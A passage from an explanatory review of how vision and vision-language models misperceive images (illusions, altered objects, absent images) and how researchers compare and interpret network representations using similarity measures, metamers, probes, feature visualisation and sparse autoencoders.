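| Physical fact | Which line is actually longer? |
| Illusion | This is an illusion; which looks longer? |
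| Kind | This is an illusion of length; which looks longer? |
| Name | This is the Müller-Lyer illusion; which looks longer? |
| Truth | The lines are the same length; which looks longer? |

Each form had three wordings, and Watanabe put each wording to the models 16 times per image. The models answered in one word, such as "top", "bottom" or "same". Both models ran with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model can reason before it answers, for a total of 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 × 4 = 460,800 answers.

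The answers depended heavily on whether the question was about fact or appearance. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the illusion and the number of illusions for which the answers followed the drawing even after the prompt stated the truth.

| Model and mode | Illusion answers, physical fact | Illusion answers, truth stated | Illusions with answers that followed the drawing |
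|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 16 of 25 |

Neither naming the illusion nor stating the truth reduced the illusion answers. Among the questions about appearance, only the warning reduced them. People respond similarly, since the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

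The percentages in the third column are hard to interpret by themselves. A prompt that states that the lines are equal and then asks which one looks longer practically invites the model to name a side, and a model might simply favour the word "top". Watanabe therefore used a second measure for the 13 illusions in which the answer names a side:

$$D=\frac{n_{\text{ill}}}{n_{\text{ill}}+n_{\text{other}}}$$

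Here $n_{\text{ill}}$ counts the answers that name the side favoured by the illusion, and $n_{\text{other}}$ counts the answers that name the other side. Suppose a model answers "top" 100 times for the normal figure and 100 times for the reversed one. Only the first hundred answers match the illusion, so *D* is 100/200, or 0.5. A model whose answers always follow the fins would answer "top" 100 times and then "bottom" 100 times, for a *D* of 1.

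After the truth was revealed, *D* averaged 0.85 for Sonnet with thinking (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 0.96) and 0.77 for Haiku with thinking. It was 0.55 for Haiku without thinking, so that model's many "illusion answers" mostly reflected a readiness to name a side. *D* leaves out the answer "same", so it measures the direction of the answers, not how often the illusion occurs. Each model and mode gave 384 answers per figure for each form of question. If 344 of them were "same" and the other 40 named the illusion side, *D* would still be 1.

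The results differed greatly between illusions, which the averages don't show. Sonnet's answers always followed the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure, but *D* stayed at about 0.5 in the Ponzo figure, which has converging lines. Newly sighted children were susceptible to both illusions.

The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images, and the difference was often zero. The models gave the illusion answer for 94 to 100 per cent of the control images of the Fraser spiral, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, all of which keep their general shape in the control version. In the Kanizsa triangle, people normally see a triangle that nobody drew. The models also reported this triangle in 90 to 100 per cent of the controls, and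 Sonnet reported it more often in the controls than in the illusion itself. These answers evidently came from recognising the figure, as Ullman had found with older models. In a preliminary check, the models had first named the illusion and its "typical" answer in summaries of their thinking.

The rotating snakes were the fifth figure of this kind, but only for Haiku. Both models usually reported that the control rotated, but Sonnet with thinking also named the direction people would see in the illusion, with a *D* of 0.99 for the neutral question. Haiku named the same direction regardless of the drawing.

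When the prompt contained a false statement, Sonnet's side answers for the illusion images mostly contradicted it, with a *D* between 0.81 and 0.87. On the control images, where nothing in the drawing favoured either side, Sonnet usually accepted the false statement. So an illusion drawing could outweigh a statement that Sonnet otherwise tended to accept.

Reversing the fins rules out a preference for the top line, but a model could still have learned from text that the line with splayed fins looks longer and applied that rule to whichever line has them. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot distinguish a human-like illusion from learned knowledge of how people describe one. The study also had no human participants, tested only two models from one developer, and allowed only one-word answers.

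The near-perfect answers about physical fact have a similar weakness. The correct answer for an illusion of size or brightness is nearly always "same", which can be found in any text on the subject. Watanabe did include images with a real difference of 10 per cent, and the models picked the correct side in 77 to 100 per cent of cases when asked the neutral question. But these were all control images without the misleading shapes, so a model could have scored just as well on the illusion images by recognising the figure and answering "same" from memory.

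Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had already tried that combination on five older models. They altered six classic illusions so that the usual answer became false, for instance by making the two central circles of the Ebbinghaus figure different in size. The models answered correctly for 24 per cent of the altered figures. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 might pass this test, but Watanabe's results don't show that it would.

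### Illusions in photographs

*Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of odd scenes, which are less famous than the classic figures. The researchers collected 650 photographs from search engines and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them. One photograph shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, and the question is whether a real grey convertible is present. The researchers kept a photograph only if three annotators misread it in the expected way at first glance.

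The best model without thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 61.39 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 59.22 per cent. Thinking helped the models explain why an illusion occurs, raising Seed-2.0's score on such questions from 50.88 to 60.32 per cent. It helped less reliably on questions about what the picture contained, and on yes-or-no questions it lowered the largest Qwen3.5 model's score from 67.98 to 64.65 per cent.

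These scores are lower than Watanabe's, but the tasks are hardly comparable. Zhao and colleagues used different models and often asked for explanations, whereas Watanabe's question about physical fact needed only a one-word answer about a simple drawing. The photographs also do not completely avoid the problem of memory, because a picture that a search engine lists under "optical illusions" may have been in a model's training data along with its explanation.

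Zhao and colleagues also asked the models simply to describe the photographs. Roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the descriptions, depending on the model, took no clear position on the illusion. Most of these described less important parts of the scene and left out the confusing part. Even if every statement in such a description were true, a reader would not learn whether there was a car in front of the van.

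### The fifth leg

Vo and colleagues mostly tested models on familiar things with one detail changed. They used image generators to give an extra leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals, checked the pictures by hand, and asked the models how many legs each animal had. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly.

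The models were right 2.12 per cent of the time on the animals with an extra leg. Across all seven kinds of picture, including the illusions, their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. People working under time pressure scored between about 45 and 96 per cent. Asking the models to check their answers, or to rely only on the image, made little difference.

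Poor counting explains part of this. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36.02 per cent accuracy, compared with 17.05 per cent for the original five. But the background also helps a model recognise the subject, and removing it raised the original five's average to 38.14 per cent and more than halved their share of expected-but-wrong answers. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by two to six points.

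This resembles Gregory's feathers on the wings of aircraft, because the model answers from its stored description of a dog, which includes four legs. But Gregory's perceiver had no way to tell which details were imaginary, whereas here the fifth leg was plainly visible, so the feasible set contained no four-legged dog. The output of the models' image encoders also contained the information, since a simple classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on that output could tell the altered leg counts from the normal ones with 95.26 per cent accuracy. The theorems on missing data do not cover this kind of error, and a sharper camera would probably not prevent it.

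An expectation can also form within a single picture. Vo and colleagues drew grids of cells containing dots or tally marks in a regular pattern, with one cell that broke it. The researchers had just invented these grids, so no model could have learned them in advance. The models' average accuracy on the odd cell was 22.44 per cent, and over half the wrong answers gave the number that would have fit the surrounding pattern.

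Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok 4. All these models are more than a year old and several generations behind, so the percentages are not a guide to current models' error rates. They do show how completely expectation could override the image in a model that scored 100 per cent on ordinary pictures, so a buyer who tested it only on normal dogs would have missed the problem.

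### Images that nobody sent

A model given no image at all can still produce a fluent report from the prompt, the words it has already written, and the patterns it learned in training.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures, such as what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing picture over 60 per cent of the time on average, without any sign of doubt. When the prompt included instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The descriptions included car number plates and expiry dates.

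They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent responses, but diseases were far more common in total. They included heart attacks and melanoma, which call for urgent action. The prompts asked for a diagnosis, which may have encouraged the model to find one, but a patient whose skin photograph failed to upload might ask the same thing.

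Standard tests of image understanding can miss this problem because many of their questions can be answered without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six such tests with the images removed, and the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average. For example, GPT-5.1 normally scored 61.5 per cent on a set of 1,042 microscopy questions. Without the images it scored 43.8 per cent (456 correct), or 71 per cent of its normal score. This ratio exaggerates the effect somewhat because it counts lucky guesses. A model that normally scores 70 per cent on a yes-or-no test would also keep 71 per cent of its score by guessing at random. However, the microscopy questions had five options, so random guessing would score only about 20 per cent.

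In another experiment, they trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models that could process images, and it beat radiologists by more than ten per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to visual findings, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A doctor using such an explanation to check the answer would find apparent evidence for it, even though the model could not process images.

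Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and their results do not show how often a model ignores an image it has received, which is harder to measure. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as an indirect sign. If both answers are "no fracture", the model may have ignored the X-ray, or the X-ray may have supported the answer the model gave from the question alone.

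Training can remove part of the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to refuse when the evidence is missing. This eliminated invented answers to blank images, although the models also began to refuse some valid images. Most of the remaining invented answers occurred when the model was given a real image of the right kind, but not the one the question was about. A hospital's software can detect a missing file without the model's help, but it is much harder to notice that the model has received another patient's chest X-ray.

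### Which errors people can anticipate

People have studied their own illusions for well over a century and have learned to work around some and use others. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists benefit from Mach bands, an illusion that exaggerates the contrast at the edge between two shades of grey and makes faint boundaries between tissues easier to see. Traffic engineers paint converging lines on roads to make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they slow down. If a machine had the same illusions, its users would have some idea when to expect them and could measure the lines or read the pixel values instead of trusting its description.

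If a machine wrongly reports that one grey patch is lighter than another, a person who has the same illusion will look again and agree with it. Adding a second sensor with the same null space fails in the same way, because it misses whatever the first one misses.

Errors that only machines make present the opposite difficulty. Hardly anyone would guess that a model that can name a dog's breed might miss its fifth leg, or that it might describe a scan it never received. Yang and colleagues add another example, sensitivity to changes in a few pixels that people cannot see. Similarly, almost invisible changes made an MRI network draw a false white line. Users cannot anticipate these errors from their own experience of seeing. Many are easy to catch by looking at the original picture, since people don't make the same mistake and can count the legs themselves. But a user who receives only the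 sentence "a dog with four legs" has no particular reason to ask for the picture.

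## Comparisons of what networks and people represent

Users could anticipate more of a machine's errors if it grouped things as they do. Gregory assumed that it would not, because a machine that learned for itself would acquire knowledge unlike ours (the third of the five assumptions). Testing this means comparing a network's representations with a person's. A network represents a picture as a row of numbers, which can't be compared entry by entry with a person's representation, so researchers compare similarities instead. They find out which pictures a person considers alike, calculate which pictures produce similar rows of numbers in the network, and measure how well the two patterns match.

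### Oranges, basketballs and boomerangs

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses the two main methods. One, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares whole tables of similarities. In an invented example, a person rates the similarity of six pairs of pictures from 0 to 10, and researchers rescale a network's similarities to the same range.

| Pair | Person | Network |
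|---|---|---|
| Orange and banana | 9 | 5 |
| Basketball and boomerang | 6 | 5 |
| Orange and basketball | 4 | 9 |
| Banana and boomerang | 3 | 3 |
| Orange and boomerang | 1 | 1 |
| Banana and basketball | 1 | 1 |

Both columns average 4. With *a* for the person's ratings and *b* for the network's, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(b-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum(a-\bar a)^2\,\sum(b-\bar b)^2}}=\frac{26}{\sqrt{48\times 46}}\approx 0.55$$

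A perfect match would score 1, and unrelated tables would score about 0. This network scores below 1 mainly because it places the orange closest to the basketball, which looks similar, while the person places it closest to the banana.

The other method uses odd-one-out judgements. People see three pictures from THINGS, a collection of object photographs, and choose the one that fits least. Researchers then find which two of the three pictures the network represents as most similar and count the remaining picture as its choice. From the orange, banana and basketball, the person leaves out the basketball and the network leaves out the banana. They also differ on the orange, basketball and boomerang, but they match on the other two sets. The network therefore scores 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

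A person and a network can make the same choice for different reasons. Both pick the boomerang as the odd one out from an orange, a banana and a boomerang. The person may pick it because it isn't a fruit, and the network because it is the only brown object.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared human judgements and network representations by describing both as combinations of dimensions, some about what an object is and some about how it looks. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and recorded how the predicted odd-one-out choice changed. People relied more on what the object is than networks did. People and networks often made the same choice based on the same dimensions, but in a sizable fraction of cases they made the same choice from strongly different representations. Such agreement may not hold for other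 objects. For example, a network that picks a boomerang as the odd one out because it is brown would go wrong if the boomerang were yellow.

### One representation for every network?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against Gregory's assumption. It proposes that networks with different designs, tasks and training data approach one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a broad set of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more.

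They also compared vision networks with language networks, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision network received only the pictures and the language network only the captions. For each item, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in each network and counted how many appeared in both lists. With $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ for the two lists of *k* neighbours, the score is the average over all *n* items:

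$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

More capable language networks scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours were shared. That is about sixteen times the overlap expected by chance, since two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 out of ten in a collection of 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

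They suggest that networks converge because few representations can serve many tasks at once, because larger networks are more likely to find a good one, and because training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The ideal solution gives any two observations a similarity equal, up to a constant, to

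$$\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}$$

If forks appear in 2 per cent of scenes but in 40 per cent of scenes that follow one with a plate, the ratio is 20 and the similarity of fork and plate is log 20. Captions would give the same ratio as photographs, so a network trained on either would learn the same similarities.

The proof requires every event in the world to produce its own distinct observation. The two-pixel sensor breaks this condition, because (5,5) and (10,0) both give a reading of 5. The proof therefore works only where the data determine the scene, contrary to Gregory's first assumption. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't strictly hold for sensors that lose information or add noise, and that two networks cannot reach the same representation from fundamentally different information.

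In one of their examples, language networks trained only on text place colour words at distances similar to those people see between the colours. This fits the findings on blind people's knowledge of colour. Counting which colours occur together in photographs produces roughly the same arrangement.

### What survives correction

Similarity scores can be high for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied 16 language models and found that untrained networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares whole similarity tables.

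Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace inflated scores to the size of the networks. A representation with more numbers per item scores higher by chance. A network with more layers also gives researchers more pairs of layers to try, and they usually report the best one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times. They took τ as the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded and rescaled the real score *s*:

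$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.5 looks respectable, but if shuffled captions can reach 0.4, the corrected score is only 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between CKA scores and the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between shared nearest neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as networks become more capable, they share more neighbours but do not place them at the same distances.

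*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the shared structure extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each network into a tree with the shortest total length, then checked which links the trees had in common. The overlap generally increased with the networks' capability. When the links also had to match in length, the overlap shrank and the trend flattened.

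*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest one per cent, so two networks may both match a car with other cars only because the collection contains nothing closer. The researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, where a vision network can find a car in the same pose and a language network can find a caption about the same model of car. The overlap between the neighbours found by one vision network and one language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks that processed the same medium kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in enlarged collections, so the measure still worked. When the researchers compared the nearest one per cent of each collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between vision and language networks was stable.

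They also tested whether more detailed captions would close the gap. Longer captions narrowed it, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Recent language models didn't continue the upward trend, at least when ranked by their scores on reasoning tests.

On this evidence, vision and language networks largely share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. The shared categories help somewhat when a user needs to know whether an object is a car, but many of the errors in earlier sections concerned details, such as a cyst in a brain scan or a dog's fifth leg, where they don't help. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the networks were right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations, and networks trained on overlapping internet data could easily learn the same ones.

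These studies compare networks with one another, and networks could converge on something that people do not share. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also compares networks with people. Vision networks that generalised better had representations that were more similar to each other and to the activity that the same natural images produced in people's visual cortex, recorded with functional MRI. This counts against the third assumption for natural images.

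The measured similarity between two vision networks depends heavily on the test, so a single figure means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated. Koepke and colleagues found RSA correlations of about 0.95 between vision networks of the same family and 0.82 between two different families. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found typical correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5 between networks on 1,854 object pictures, using a stricter correlation that discounts variation the networks' similarity tables share for statistical reasons.

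### Images that only a network can recognise

Comparisons on ordinary pictures cannot show how a network would respond to pictures that no camera would take, but researchers can construct some of these pictures. *MAME* defines metamers as stimuli that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same to people as pure yellow light.

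Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks and showed them to people. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers record the activity that a natural image produces at one layer of the network, then adjust a synthetic image, the metamer, until it produces matching activity there. Every later layer works from that activity, so the network processes the metamer much like the original.

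Participants sorted the synthetic images into 16 categories, so guessing would be about 6 per cent accurate. They could still recognise some of the images matched at early layers, but images matched at deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The result held across more than a dozen network designs, and two hearing networks produced a similar result in a task with 793 spoken words. Changes to training made the images easier to recognise, especially adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, but none made them fully recognisable. The vision networks included AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which are old designs, so these results do not measure current systems.

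A metamer resembles a scene hidden in a sensor's null space, except that the sensor records the difference between the dog and the noise, and the network then discards it. The practical danger is limited, since a user will rarely photograph anything like a metamer by accident. The result is still a strong test of the third assumption, because a person and a network that both label a photograph a dog may differ completely in what else they would label a dog.

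The differences between networks and people may come mostly from the peculiarities of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that people could not recognise late-layer metamers made for one network. The researchers then made metamers for several networks, alternating between them every few steps so that each image had to suit them all. With suitable settings, the images looked natural and people could recognise them. What the networks shared was apparently closer to human vision than what was peculiar to each, which fits the modest convergence in the other studies.

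### Patterns that people overlook

A network can also use information that people miss. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that this explains adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. They argued that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the correct label well but are fragile and incomprehensible to people.

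In one experiment, researchers altered images so that a network misclassified them, then changed the labels to match the network's mistakes. A picture that people would still call a dog might now carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures generalised well to new, unaltered images, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Since the visible animal did not match the label, the network must have learned to recognise cats from the faint alterations. When the researchers instead removed such fragile patterns from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The patterns therefore contained useful information, at least for those collections of images.

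Later work qualifies the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples only exploit blind spots in one particular network rather than using predictive patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile patterns are entangled with ones people recognise, so they may be easier to interpret than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* cites an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance for most of them.

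People can test the labels without seeing the pattern, as with the probe's "class 41 ground". But they need cases with known answers, and a pattern that worked in one collection of photographs may be absent from another.

### Training a network towards human judgements

Engineers can also make a network's similarities more like people's. *Human alignment of neural network representations* learned a linear transformation of each network's representation, which strengthens some directions and weakens others, to match people's odd-one-out choices. The researchers then measured accuracy on images they had held back. In the invented example, suppose the transformation weakens roundness and orange colour, so that the similarity between the orange and the basketball falls from 9 to 3 and nothing else changes. The network then matches the person on all four sets of three, and the correlation rises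 from 0.55 to 0.94.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* found that fitting very different networks to human choices moved them towards a shared arrangement. A high score after such training therefore shows that researchers can extract a human-like arrangement from a network, but not that the network already had one.

People also judge similarity at several levels, separating animals from vehicles, dogs from cats and one breed from another. A network might match them only at the broadest level. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) addresses the harder task of matching human judgments at several levels.

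Human-like networks may cope better with unfamiliar inputs, because the vision networks that generalised better also matched brain activity more closely. But a third factor, such as better training data, could produce both, in which case making a network's judgements more human-like would not by itself make it generalise better. The transformed network in the example would also be worse than the original at grouping dangerous objects on a planet where everything round and orange was dangerously hot. As in Gregory's dilemma, its reports would be easier for people to follow because they left out a distinction that people had never needed.

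### Galaxies, molecules and radar

Most of these networks learned from photographs that people took and chose. Huh and colleagues recognise a related bias, which is that researchers in the field often try to imitate human reasoning and performance. Similarities between networks and people may partly reflect that aim. Tests with other kinds of data resemble the case of Gregory's machine a little more closely.

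Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, gave images and spectra of galaxies to eleven families of networks, few of which had been trained on astronomy. They tested how well simple formulas could predict physical properties, such as mass, from each network's representations of 45,000 galaxies. Larger networks tended to allow more accurate predictions, with rank correlations between size and accuracy of 0.51 for infrared images and 0.59 for visible-light images. Networks that allowed better predictions also shared more nearest neighbours, even when one network processed images and the other processed spectra. The spectrum network had never received a natural image, so some of the common structure evidently comes from the galaxies themselves.

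Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, then tested whether such networks are interchangeable. They compared data from different telescopes across 36 networks and found significant neighbourhood matches in all 139 comparisons. They also fitted a formula to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance, from a network's representation of one telescope's images, and applied it to the representation of another telescope's images of the same galaxies. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. $R^2$ averaged 0.50 for the original telescope but was negative in every test on the other telescope, with a median of −1.43.

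Two maps of a city can show the same streets next to each other even if one has north at the top and the other has south. Someone who learned from the first map that "up" means north will go the wrong way with the second. The galaxy representations have a similar problem, which the neighbourhood score does not detect.

Networks' representations can be more alike on inputs they handle poorly. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the accurate models had similar representations, while the weak models' representations differed from one another. On very different structures, nearly all the models performed poorly and had almost the same representation, which lacked key information about the structures.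 Agreement among such models about an unfamiliar structure is therefore not good evidence that they are right.

*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) found a different kind of failure in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. It tested them on microscope images and pictures of rangoli (a South Asian decorative art), neither of which is an ImageNet category. Images of the same kind produced less consistent activity than images of cats or cars did, and the networks gave them many unrelated labels. A person who saw those labels together might at least suspect that the networks had no suitable category.

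Wrong descriptions of radar images may be more convincing. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) warns that vision-language models trained on ordinary satellite pictures may mistake a radar shadow for an optical one, or describe a strong radar echo in terms of colour. Gregory's file cards would produce the same mistake, since the only card for a dark patch beside a building lists blocked sunlight as the cause.

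*Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) first trained a radar encoder to match an image encoder's representation, to make radar input usable by a vision-language model. Its aligned radar models had hallucination scores of 0.30 to 0.38, compared with 0.54 for a camera system without this step. But when the radar encoder was too complex for the roughly 8,000 training frames, the language model added plausible objects that the radar signal could not support. Matching the image representation made the reports more accurate in familiar street scenes, which contain objects that people have already photographed and named.

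Even the astronomical tests relied on human choices. Borrell and colleagues turned the telescope data into three-colour pictures to suit networks trained on natural images, and they judged the representations by properties that astronomers already knew how to measure. If a network had learned something about galaxies that astronomers have no name for, the formulas would not have found it. None of these experiments tested a machine like Gregory's, which would form its categories without people choosing the pictures or writing the labels.

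## Attempts to read a network's interpretation from its internal activity

A similarity score describes how a network arranges thousands of pictures, but not how it interpreted the picture it has just received. A user who cannot see the scene, like the controllers of Gregory's probe, might try to inspect the machine's perceptual hypothesis instead. The hypothesis must be somewhere in the network's activity, and researchers have built several tools for making that activity readable.

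### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity while leaving the network itself unchanged. Suppose they want to know whether a vision network represents an extra leg on an animal. They run labelled pictures through the network and record the activity at one layer as a vector *h* for each picture. Then they fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

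$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for animals with an extra leg and near 0 for normal ones. If the formula also works on new pictures, the layer contains the information. Researchers keep the formula simple because an elaborate one might work out the answer from details that the network had never put together.

The classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of image encoders was a probe, and it usually detected the altered leg counts that the vision-language models almost always got wrong. A user with the probe would have learned more than a user who asked the model. But the probe's answer was not the model's perceptual hypothesis, which was four legs. To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change *h* along the direction *w* and see whether the network's answer changes.

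Probes also need labels, so someone must think of the question and know the answers for the training images. Nobody could have trained a probe for "class 41 ground". A probe can also fail when conditions change, as Duraphe and colleagues' redshift formula did when they applied it to images from another telescope.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation doesn't need labels. It produces a picture that strongly activates one unit of a network, such as a single channel in a layer. The procedure starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation *a*. It then adjusts the whole image *x* in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

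$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

Here η is the step size. Extra constraints keep the picture from turning into meaningless speckle. If the final picture is full of feathers, one would naturally conclude that the unit detects feathers.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether pictures of what activates a unit help people predict how it will respond to new images. For each of 767 units from nine networks, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the explanatory images were ordinary photographs, participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants did worse with synthetic visualisations for every network. The newest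 designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, were harder to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

The two new photographs in this test came from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and fell close to chance with visualisations. A person who recognises the images that activate a unit most strongly may therefore have little idea how it responds to most others.

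Even the 80 per cent figure may overstate how well people understand the units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that people can sometimes pass the test by grouping similar objects. In its example, the images that activate the unit least make it easy to conclude that the unit isn't a corn detector. A participant can then choose the right photograph without being able to describe what the unit detects.

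Better visualisations help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) showed 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and asked them to predict how a unit would respond. Their success depended on the visualisation method and the network. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a method that 58 participants found easier to understand. In the hardest task, they saw only a generated image and described it in a few words, and VITAL's median similarity score was more than 0.2 better.

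A visualisation can be easy to describe and still misrepresent how the network normally works. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this with visualisations of the output units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, the activity produced by photographs of a class was about as similar to that produced by photographs of unrelated objects as to that produced by the class's own visualisation. The similarity to the visualisation increased only in the last third. They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while barely affecting its behaviour on photographs.

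Geirhos and colleagues then proved a more general limit. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a person knows the two images that produce those extremes. If the person guesses 5 for every other image, the error can never exceed 5. Without strong additional knowledge about the unit, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could have the same extremes and respond quite differently to other images.

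This is much like the kernel-size argument, with the network in place of the scene. A visualisation is a measurement of a unit, and many different units fit the same measurement. Visualisations may be more reliable for real units than in the worst case, but the test on Inception-V1 used a real network that nobody had tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a theory about it.

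### Sparse autoencoders

One unit often responds to several unrelated patterns, which makes any single picture of it misleading. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

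The first step turns the activity *h* into a longer list *z* of feature strengths, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero.

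For example, suppose the activity is (3, 3) and the available directions are "whisker" (1, 0), "ear" (0, 1) and "cat face" (0.71, 0.71). Whisker and ear, each at strength 3, together rebuild the activity perfectly, and so does cat face alone at 4.24. Without the sparsity term, the two descriptions would score equally well. With it, the penalty is 6λ for whisker and ear but 4.24λ for cat face, so training favors cat face. The term also makes the chosen feature too weak. If λ is 1, the best strength for cat face is 3.74 instead of 4.24. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) discuss this error as feature shrinkage in *Aligned Training*. A variant called TopK avoids the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

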